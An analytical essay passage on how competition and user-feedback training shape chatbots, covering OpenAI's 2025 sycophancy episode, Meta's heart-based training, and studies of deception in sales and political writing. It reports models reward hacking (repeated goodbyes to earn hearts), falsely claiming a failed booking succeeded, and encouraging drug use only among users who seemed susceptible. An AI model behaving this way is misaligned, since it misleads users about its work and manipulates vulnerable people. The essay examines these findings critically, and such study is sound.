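With a single company, limiting the user's total time to what she would spend on a harmless product (0.69 in the example) reduces addictiveness to zero. With two or more companies, no limit on total time achieves this, because they still compete for shares of whatever time remains. A limit can still help. In the table, cutting her time from 2 to 1 halves addictiveness and raises her benefit from 0 to 0.07. A separate limit for each product, set at the right level, would remove addictiveness. The SMART Act, a US bill that Ichihashi and Kim mention, would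 have made companies limit the time people spend on their services.

Nobody in this model would choose to limit their own use, because one person's limit doesn't change what companies offer everybody. But the two-system user has a reason to set a limit, since a break gives system 2 a chance to stop using the product. Whether self-imposed limits work therefore depends on why people overuse a product. For assistants, a time limit would also stop people from finishing useful work.

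Flat fees remove the reward for addictiveness more directly. In the model, if companies earn only a flat fee, however long people stay, they all choose zero addictiveness. Each company charges as much as it can without the user dropping its product, and if there is only one company, its fee takes the user's entire benefit.

Fees make products less addictive, but a user can still be worse off paying for harmless products than using addictive ones for free. Suppose she has one unit of time and spending it costs her nothing. With the same formula for the products' value, two free products leave her with 0.56, and two paid ones leave her with 0.48 after fees. If she drops an addictive product, the time she saves is worth more on the other one, so companies have to offer her more to keep her. Ichihashi and Kim prove that free products are always better for the user when there are at least two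 companies and her total time is fixed and costless.

### When a rival becomes more addictive

Companies also respond to each other over time. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app that can earn more today by showing content that makes people less likely to return. In its Instagram example, a user with moderate interest opens the app on 60% of days, and one with high interest on 90%. The company earns 1 per visit if it keeps interest moderate. Raising interest to the high level costs it 6 in lost income at the first visit.

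At first the company prefers moderate interest, which is worth 12.4 in discounted future income, versus 12.1 for high interest. When its competitors become more addictive, someone who skips Instagram for a day may get absorbed in another app, so her chance of returning the next day halves. Moderate interest is now worth 9.4 and high interest 10.7, so the company accepts the initial loss, which the paper interprets as showing fewer ads, and people use Instagram on more than 80% of days.

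So the company earns less than before and people use its product more, but it is less clear whether users are better off. The paper describes the company's response both as showing fewer ads and as becoming more addictive, and it calls the high-interest user addicted. The model uses a single number for interest, satisfaction and addiction, so it can't separate the two kinds of engagement that Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish. For example, a companion whose users might leave for a rival could raise daily use by removing ads or by sending messages that make people feel guilty for staying away.

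In the general model, a lower chance that people will return encourages a company to invest in keeping them only if they already use the product often. If they use it little, the lower chance can make the investment less worthwhile.

### Better models, fewer people served

When companies compete, better technology can also leave users worse off. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies companies that each choose one answer for each type of user they can recognize. Users then go to a company that gives them the right answer.

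To put their example in terms of letters, suppose 60% of users want a formal letter, 40% want a friendly one, and three companies can't tell who wants which. Any single model fails at least 40% of users. But in equilibrium two companies offer formal letters and one offers friendly letters, so everybody can find what they want. The company offering friendly letters has no reason to switch, because its market share would fall from 40% to a third.

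Better data now let all three companies divide users into two equal groups. In the first group, 80% want a formal letter and 20% want a friendly one. In the second, 60% want a friendly letter. The best single model now fails only 30% of users. The companies still offer both kinds of letter to the second group. In the first group, a company that specialized in friendly letters would win only 20% of users instead of the third it gets by offering formal ones, so all three offer formal letters. This leaves 10% of all users without the friendly letter they want, whereas previously nobody went without.

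In general, when *m* companies compete, at least one serves any minority that makes up more than 1/*m* of its group, so more companies protect smaller minorities. Further improving the models also helps eventually, because the companies misjudge fewer people's wishes.

The same pattern appeared in simulations with 50,000 images and between three and eight companies, which built their classifiers on one of five image-recognition networks. In a task with two categories, an older network called AlexNet made more errors than the newer ResNet50 when a single company used it. But when five or eight companies competed, users encountered fewer errors overall if all the companies used AlexNet, while ResNet50 was still better with three or four companies.

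Jagadeesan and colleagues leave generative AI to future work. Chatbots avoid part of the problem because a user who wants a friendlier letter can ask for one. But she can't ask for an alternative she hasn't thought of, or easily recognize the right answer to a difficult legal question. As companies become better at predicting what most people like, they may all offer it to everyone. Every product that people with less common tastes use would then pull their preferences in the same direction.

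### Gains that companies share and gains they take from each other

These models mostly take people's underlying tastes as given. A simple example with invented numbers shows when companies would pay to change those tastes. Two companies each choose how much effort, *e*, to put into changing users' tastes, at a cost of e² to each company.

Suppose first that the shift benefits both companies. Each unit of effort by either one adds 4 to their combined income, and they split it equally. Company 1 earns:

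2(e₁ + e₂) − e₁²

An extra unit of effort brings the first product's owner 2 and costs it about 2e₁, where e₁ is its current effort, so it stops at an effort of 1. A joint owner of both products would receive the full 4 from each extra unit and choose an effort of 2 for each product.

Now suppose effort only takes users from the rival. Each unit brings one company 4 and costs the other 4, so company 1 earns:

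4e₁ − 4e₂ − e₁²

Each company chooses an effort of 2. A joint owner would choose 0, since moving users between its own products earns nothing.

| Effect of the shift | Effort of each rival | Profit of each rival | Joint owner's effort per product | Joint owner's profit per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies gain | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| One gains what the other loses | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Competition thus weakens the incentive to create shifts that benefit both companies and creates an incentive for shifts that only move users between them. More generally, let *g* be a company's gain from each unit of its own effort, and *h* the other company's gain from that same unit. If *g* is positive, a competing company chooses effort *g*/2, while a single owner of both companies chooses (*g* + *h*)/2, or zero if that is negative. Competition therefore increases effort whenever *h* is negative.

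Adding a third company widens the gap. If all three share the gain of 4 equally, each chooses an effort of 0.67, but each still chooses 2 if it takes 4 from the other two combined.

In the second row of the table, both companies lose money and would both gain by agreeing to stop, as when limiting addictiveness raises everyone's profits. *Double Marginalization and Misplacement in Online Advertising* (White, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem, in which people use several websites in combination to meet a need. The sites show more ads than is best even for the industry. As with effort in the first row, each site does too little to limit ads because other sites share the benefit.

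### Which chatbot behaviours belong to each kind

When one company's chatbot makes people more willing to use chatbots in general, other companies gain too. If the bookkeeper gets used to telling a companion about her day, she may later confide in ChatGPT as well. Other habits that could carry over are asking a chatbot before asking a friend and handing over writing she used to do herself. The shift towards choosing an AI over a human in the emotion-sharing experiment could also benefit other companies, if it extends to their products.

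Some shared shifts are good for users. A company that makes its chatbot more reliable may also increase well-founded trust in chatbots generally, but it receives only part of the benefit. Competition could then lead companies to invest too little in building trust, just as it could limit how much they invest in making users dependent.

The second kind includes behaviours that tie people to one product, such as encouraging attachment to one persona, building a taste for one company's writing style, and making users suspicious of rival products. The participant in Pyo and colleagues' study who preferred Claude's calm style had such a taste, though nothing suggests that Anthropic set out to create it. A company that owned both Claude and ChatGPT would have little reason to pay for such loyalty.

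Many behaviours have both effects. Flattery might make people enjoy chatbots more in general, which helps every company, but it might also hurt a plain-spoken rival by making it seem cold. The sign of h then depends on what the rival offers.

Whether competition helps or harms users also depends on whether the market is growing. McCarthy and his colleagues found market-wide growth, which suggests that one company's efforts may still be bringing its rivals new users. Once most people who want a chatbot have one, companies will have to grow largely by winning rivals' users or by getting each person to use their chatbots more. They will probably then have a stronger incentive to create exclusive loyalties.

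### Subscriptions, computing costs and tasks

A flat subscription gives a company less reason to prolong sessions, but the company still gains by making people reluctant to cancel. In the version of Ichihashi and Kim's model with fees, a company can charge as much as the user would lose by dropping its product. A companion company could increase that loss by offering better conversations or by making the end of the relationship more painful. The model has no switching costs, so its prediction of zero addictiveness doesn't cover the second method. The prediction also doesn't apply to free users who see ads.

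Computing costs weaken the incentive to attract heavy use. In the illustration of companies taking users from each other, if the new users bring in 4 but cost 3 to serve, each company chooses an effort of 0.5 instead of 2. Cheaper computing weakens this restraint, and charging per message can reverse it because income then rises with use.

The predictions also depend on the task. The bookkeeper has a certain number of letters to write to late-paying clients, and a more absorbing chatbot won't give her more. Since her total use for this purpose is nearly fixed, companies compete mainly over who gets it. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition does the most harm in this situation, but only if companies win attention by lowering quality. A client's reply gives her some evidence of whether a letter worked, so she should favor the chatbot that writes better letters. But when she asks whether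 to take a client to court, she may never learn whether the advice was good, and she could choose a chatbot for its confident tone instead.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that a service used for work may lose fewer users after a break than one used for leisure, because outside obligations bring them back. By that reasoning, a companion company has more to lose when a user skips an evening than OpenAI does when a user goes a day without asking for a letter, and has more reason to work on the user's wish to return. Competition is therefore most likely to help users with tasks whose results they can check, and most likely to harm them when products compete for their limited evening time and they can't easily tell whether an enjoyable conversation did them any good. People use assistants for both purposes, often with the same model, so training the model to win evening conversations could also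 affect the letters it writes.

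## How competition for users enters the training of chatbots

A company that fears losing users to a rival has to turn that fear into a target, such as a number of daily users, and then change its chatbot's training to raise that number. Companies rarely explain such decisions in public. OpenAI's decisions in 2025 are the best documented, because two detailed sources cover them. The company published an account of one failure, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The fuller record doesn't mean that OpenAI behaved worse than its rivals.

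### Training on millions of choices

OpenAI began to measure ChatGPT's use systematically in early 2023, while Google was still trying to catch up. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected because they didn't see why the number of users mattered. Until then, OpenAI had cared about whether its demonstrations impressed people.

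OpenAI also changed whose preferences it trained on. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". (Low (2025) reposted the article as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.) Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same request and asked which they preferred. OpenAI used a distillation of those choices to train GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024.

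With so many choices, a company can detect very slight preferences that a panel of raters would probably miss. If users choose between two styles *n* times, the margin of error on the winning style's share is about 1/√*n*. With 400 choices the margin is 5 percentage points, so a 52% preference for the warmer style can't be distinguished from a tie. With a million choices the margin is 0.1 points, so even a 50.2% preference is detectable.

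People who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that early versions trained heavily on user signals barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them much more than expected. One said the method had produced a "wow" bump in daily users, well beyond statistical significance. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

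### The April 2025 update

For an update in April 2025, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

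Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt wrong because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering users more than the facts or their interests warrant. OpenAI released HH anyway and completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April.

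Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The earlier version, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. But GG had also brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI didn't want to lose, so OpenAI made it the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The withdrawal removed the flattery that users had found ridiculous but left a milder form in place.

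Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The count can't show how many would have become ill anyway, and OpenAI considers AI's causal role an open question.

### OpenAI's own explanation

OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account published on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

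A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a plain answer 0.2 points above a flattering one. The thumbs data add 0.12 points to the flattering answer, and the memory change adds another 0.12 because the model can now refer to things the user is proud of. The plain answer still wins with either change alone, so engineers who test the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.04 points, and training starts to favour it.

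OpenAI also explained why its checks had failed. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before a launch measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the A/B test results instead of their impression, and later called this "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, whereas the employees described a channel devoted to it. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem outside the formal tests. Either way, decision-makers had heard an objection and gave more weight to data on what users liked.

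Short-term feedback probably doesn't explain the whole failure, because HH also improved daily return visits, which are a longer-term signal than a thumbs up. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that would have stopped HH only if the company had measured satisfaction by something other than whether people came back.

OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to test every new version for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) pointed out in July that the company had published no technical details of its fixes, so outsiders couldn't check them. It also noted that OpenAI had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing two weeks before the update.

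### Code Orange and code red

OpenAI uses colour-coded alerts to move staff onto urgent problems. It declared a "code orange" in the spring of 2025 to deal with sycophancy. GPT-5, released that August, was less agreeable. After some users protested that they had lost a friend, OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

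Google then released Gemini 3 in November, to wide praise. About two weeks later, on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" and called for a surge of work on ChatGPT, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported. In his memo, he asked for improvement through "better use of user signals", which he said should, for example, put OpenAI at the top of "things like LM arena", a public leaderboard of chatbots. He also asked for more personalization.

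*Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) gives some of the figures behind the alarm: Gemini's app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the autumn, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November. ChatGPT also missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In 2026, ChatGPT's share of assistant users fell below half for the first time, according to *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026).

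Altman postponed other projects, including advertising and shopping features meant to bring in money, to free people to work on ChatGPT. The company in Calvano and colleagues' model similarly gives up advertising income to keep users when its rivals become harder to leave. In the short run, competition kept some advertisements out of ChatGPT, but it also made the company more interested in which answers users would click on as better.

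The code red itself may be less significant than it sounds. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company declares one whenever it wants to focus on one topic. It had declared earlier ones in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, within two weeks of the memo, but Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, told reporters the model had been in development for months. She said the code red had helped the launch but had not determined its timing.

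OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return, since returning shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports this, because it assumes that the far-sighted part of a person decides whether to open the app, which makes return visits better evidence of value than long sessions. But the argument fails for people who open the app out of habit, and for those who enjoy being told they are right and misjudge how this affects them.

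OpenAI also told Schechner and colleagues that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable. It said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from having too much influence. This is compatible with Altman's memo, since a company can make better use of a signal either by filtering it or by giving it more weight.

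### LM Arena as a shared contest

On LM Arena, anyone can ask two models the same question and choose the better answer. The site ranks models by these choices. GPT-4o reached the top with record scores in 2024, and people inside OpenAI followed the ranking closely. Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models there in November 2025.

The contest has almost the same format as the comparisons that OpenAI shows inside ChatGPT and uses to calculate an internal "win rate". Training on user choices therefore also prepares a model for the leaderboard. This may explain why early versions of GPT-4o, one of which OpenAI entered anonymously, did far better there than their scores in science and reasoning suggested. People vote when they first read the answers, so a high rank reflects their first impressions and can't show whether the advice worked a month later.

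A ranking also changes what companies gain from effort, because one company can move up only if another moves down. As in the earlier illustration of companies that take users from each other, rivals then put in effort that a joint owner would avoid. Companies that train for the same voters also aim at the same taste, even if their own customers want something else. The bookkeeper could then find that ChatGPT and Gemini have the same manner and take that as a sign that both are right.

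Gemini 3's lead doesn't show how Google trained it, and not all competition is over how charming a chatbot is in conversation. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the market for business customers and OpenAI 27%. (OpenAI disputes the figures and notes that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.) Businesses can often test whether a model does their work, so competition for them probably rewards ability more than flattery. Companies also copy each other's products. The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse* describes OpenAI's response to personal agents from SpaceX and Meta. That response needn't change how OpenAI's models talk to people.

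### Rivalry or ordinary product metrics

Even without competitors, OpenAI would probably want more subscribers, run A/B tests and prefer the version that brought people back. The choice of HH is consistent with this. In the employees' account, OpenAI chose HH despite a team's misgivings because its test results were good, and nobody gave a rival's product as the reason. OpenAI had also started to count daily users when it was far ahead of its rivals.

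Competition between companies may have contributed indirectly. Schechner and colleagues report that GPT-4o's success with users led engineers to keep relying on user signals. The signs of success they mention include the model's LM Arena ranking and daily use. If the ranking influenced the engineers' decision, competition helped shape the April update before anyone declared an emergency. But the article doesn't distinguish the ranking's influence from that of daily use, and the daily figures alone would have given engineers a reason to continue.

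The October and December messages are direct evidence of rivalry. Turley and Altman both cited competitors, and both made requests that affect users. Turley asked for more daily visits, and Altman asked for greater use of user feedback. But neither message shows what happened to ChatGPT's answers, and no one has traced the December memo to a particular change in the model's behaviour. It is well documented that user feedback led to flattery in April, but the role of rivals in that case is unclear.

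Competition could also have helped end the April episode. People who found ChatGPT absurd could switch to another assistant, and OpenAI acted within three days. But the threat of losing users only discourages faults that users dislike. GG's milder flattery drew less protest, and when GPT-5 reduced the flattery further, Turley complained that the model wasn't connecting with people.

### Heart reactions at Meta

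Meta has tested the effect of user signals on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the signal is the heart that users of Meta AI can attach to an answer, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. When the share of a new user's messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation may arise because people who already like a product both give more hearts and stay longer.

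They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which answers would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated almost perfectly (0.95) with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and they differed in the weight on hearts:

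| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Farewells were therefore twice as likely as other messages to get one, and the model learned to say them. In some conversations the aggressive version said goodbye in every message, even when the user had only typed gibberish.

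The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from 1 heart per thousand messages to 1.28. The version that achieved it lost 16% on helpfulness, although Han and colleagues summarize the gain as maintaining helpfulness and safety. Safety scores fell in both versions. The smaller gain, 9.7%, is uncertain because it barely reaches statistical significance, even in a test that treats every prompt as independent when one person may send many.

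People would notice the change in tone most. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, without getting longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. An assistant trained on hearts would therefore learn mostly from people who use it as a companion, and would then use the same tone for other tasks.

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. HH, which also learned from users' approval, instead erred toward keeping people talking. Approval and time spent are therefore separate goals, and a company that trains for one may lose some of the other. Whether a chatbot that wins approval also holds users' attention seems to depend on when and why they press the heart button.

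Meta's experiment is about user signals and compared only Meta's own models, so it doesn't test competition with rivals. It does show that the method isn't unique to OpenAI.

### Twenty film characters choose a product

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, claim to show that competition itself makes language models less honest. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

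For each product, the model wrote two pitches. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers and chose a pitch as each one. The paper's examples of these customers are film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the first training method, the model learned to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 products and tested them on 1,024 others, and did the same for candidates and articles.

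A larger model, GPT-4o, judged the results. It classed campaign statements and posts as disinformation if they included numbers that weren't in the source, whether by honest mistake or on purpose. It classed charged phrases such as "take back" as populism. The table gives the share of texts with each fault, with the relative change in brackets.

| Fault | Model | Before training | After training on choices | After training on choices and comments |
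|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
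| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

Most of the rates went up, but many of the relative changes are based on small numbers. The 57% rise in misrepresentation, for example, was from about 9 misleading pitches out of 1,024 to about 15. El and Zou had GPT-4o judge the texts three times and averaged the results, which reduces errors in the judging but doesn't show how much the rates would vary if they trained the model again.

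Llama's rate of disinformation on social media started much higher than the other model's but fell, even as its posts became more popular with the simulated audience. Training on approval therefore doesn't always reward fabrication, and whether disinformation rises or falls may depend on the model's habits before training.

The headline figures also need care, because the abstract pairs gains with harms from different training methods or models. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from training on choices alone, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from training on comments as well. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. In the case with the 57% rise, Qwen became less honest but hardly sold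 more. Customers chose its new pitches over its old ones 50.08% of the time.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, income, education level and whether they lived in the city or the country. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in elections stayed level on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The effects on misrepresentation and populism therefore look more robust than the other two.

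They also tested whether real people would agree with the simulated customers. Participants read pairs of sales pitches, one from Llama before training and one from Llama after it, and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly the rate the simulation had predicted. But the choices came from only 38 people judging pitches for 49 products, so they aren't as independent as the significance test assumes. The test also covered only sales, and it measured which pitch people liked but not whether they liked it because it was misleading.

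### Does the experiment test competition?

*Moloch's Bargain* does not include a condition without competition. During training, both pitches come from the same model, and in the tests the trained model competes against its earlier version. No second company learns from its losses and responds. The experiment varies whether a model has learned from an audience's approval. A monopolist could run the same training by asking its customers which of two pitches they preferred.

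A test of competition would need to keep the audience the same and change the market. In one version, customers could buy from a single seller or buy nothing. In another, they could choose between two sellers that both retrain after every round. If misrepresentation rose more in the second market, competition would explain the difference. It might also rise less, since a second seller could point out the first one's false claims.

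The simulated customers also never receive what they buy. In one example, a trained model called a watch case silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer who received a plastic case could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication in this way. The results therefore apply most to claims that people can't check, or won't check until much later.

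*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compares language models with and without competition, but it makes them compete through a prompt, not through training. Groups of four or ten models debated one another. Without the prompt, they showed only a little puffery, or inflated claims about themselves. The prompt increased puffery a good deal and also led to inflammatory language and aggression, but sycophancy stayed minimal. ChatGPT-4o was the least competitive of the four models, even though a version of GPT-4o had caused the flattery crisis.

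This suggests that competing with other models and seeking a user's approval can produce different faults. A model competing against others before a judge boasts and attacks, while a model trained on one user's thumbs up agrees with that user. But the debaters were talking to each other, so they had little chance to flatter a customer, and a prompt for one debate is very different from months of training.

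### Learning whom to manipulate

An average can also hide what a model does to a few people. Before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) how training on user feedback could lead to this. They had Llama-3-8B, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down. They then retrained it towards the approved answers and away from the disapproved ones, and repeated this several times.

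When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, it had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, it encouraged users with drug problems to take drugs because they had said they wanted to.

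Most real people wouldn't reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues reran the drug conversations and similar ones with a mixed population. Only 2% of users would approve of harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users and gave everyone else sensible advice. It could do this without being told which users were gullible, because other differences between the descriptions worked as cues.

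Good advice pleases 98% of users and harmful encouragement pleases the other 2%, so a model that can tell the two groups apart can please everyone by giving each group the response it prefers. A model has less opportunity to do this with paid raters because it usually knows nothing about them, whereas a user's own messages can reveal a great deal.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harm in the drug conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped more, but in the booking task the trained model then tried to talk people out of their trips instead of lying to them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

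All the users in these experiments were simulations set up to reward harm. The results show that a model can learn to pick out susceptible people, but not how often this happens in commercial training. Similar behaviour also emerged in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, when every user rewarded it.

The Meta experiment came later and used real people, but it wasn't designed to find such targeting. Han and colleagues divided their results by type of conversation, not by how vulnerable the user was. They found a cheerful tone and too many goodbyes, which anyone could see by reading a sample of answers. A change that affected one user in fifty might not appear in such a sample.

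A change that appeals only to the susceptible 2% of users could still affect which version a company releases. Suppose a new version raises their approval by 50 percentage points and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Average approval then rises by one point. With a million ratings, that is ten times the margin of error, so the A/B test would show a clear improvement. A company that found and removed the cause would lose the extra point, and its model would then appear slightly worse than that of a rival that hadn't looked for it.

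## Flattery and agreement as ways to win users

A recommender can flatter the bookkeeper only indirectly. If she thinks people who pay late are cheats, it can show her a video by someone who agrees, if one exists, but the speaker has never heard of her client. A chatbot can tell her she is right about that client and cite details she typed a minute ago.

A chatbot can affirm people with opposite views. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) give the example of someone who asks whether movies are getting longer, "or is it just me?" That person is likely to get an affirming answer, and so is someone who asks whether movies are getting shorter. Chatbots also give way when users object. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, summarizes a study by Fanous and colleagues, who challenged the answers of three companies' models on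 mathematics and medicine. The models showed sycophantic behaviour in 58% of interactions, from 57% for ChatGPT to 62% for Gemini, although this includes cases where the user was right and the model corrected itself. Kelley and Riedl (2026) note in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* that information about a user's personality and past conversations gives a model more to tailor its agreement to.

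Whether sycophancy changes people is a separate question from whether competition leads companies to supply more of it. Flattery could be popular without doing any harm, or it could be harmful but so unpopular that no company would want to increase it.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

The broadest test of the first question is an experiment with about 1,500 US adults in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much money to put into shares, and how much tax somebody owed. After reading about a decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then made about a third of the decisions on their own. For the others, they first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, starting with a message that mentioned their leaning.

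The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and came in two versions. The baseline version had instructions meant to make it respond like products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version added an instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

Even the baseline version was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning. In all 30 tasks, it agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticized.

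The main outcome was the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the average gap was 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices on a task vary). After a baseline conversation, people who had leaned towards a higher number chose 0.11 standard deviations lower, and those who had leaned towards a lower number chose 0.10 higher. This shrank the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. By a lenient standard of statistical significance, it narrowed significantly in ten tasks and widened significantly in only one, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee.

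Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the result, and 82% wrongly thought the chatbot would push people further apart.

The more sycophantic version raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%, and the convergence almost disappeared. The gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance. So sycophancy did push people towards their first idea. The rest of the advice outweighed that push in the baseline version but only roughly cancelled it out in the more sycophantic one.

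Convergence isn't always an improvement. In tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. How much to give a stranger has no agreed answer, so if people's choices become more alike, they may have noticed something they had overlooked, or they may have adopted the chatbot's leaning. The experiment also recorded choices minutes after a conversation, so it can't show whether anyone's preferences changed permanently.

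### Whether people correct for flattery

Surprisingly, the one-sided chatbot brought people's choices closer together. It gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and the two kinds were associated with people's choices about equally strongly, but in opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and correct for it.

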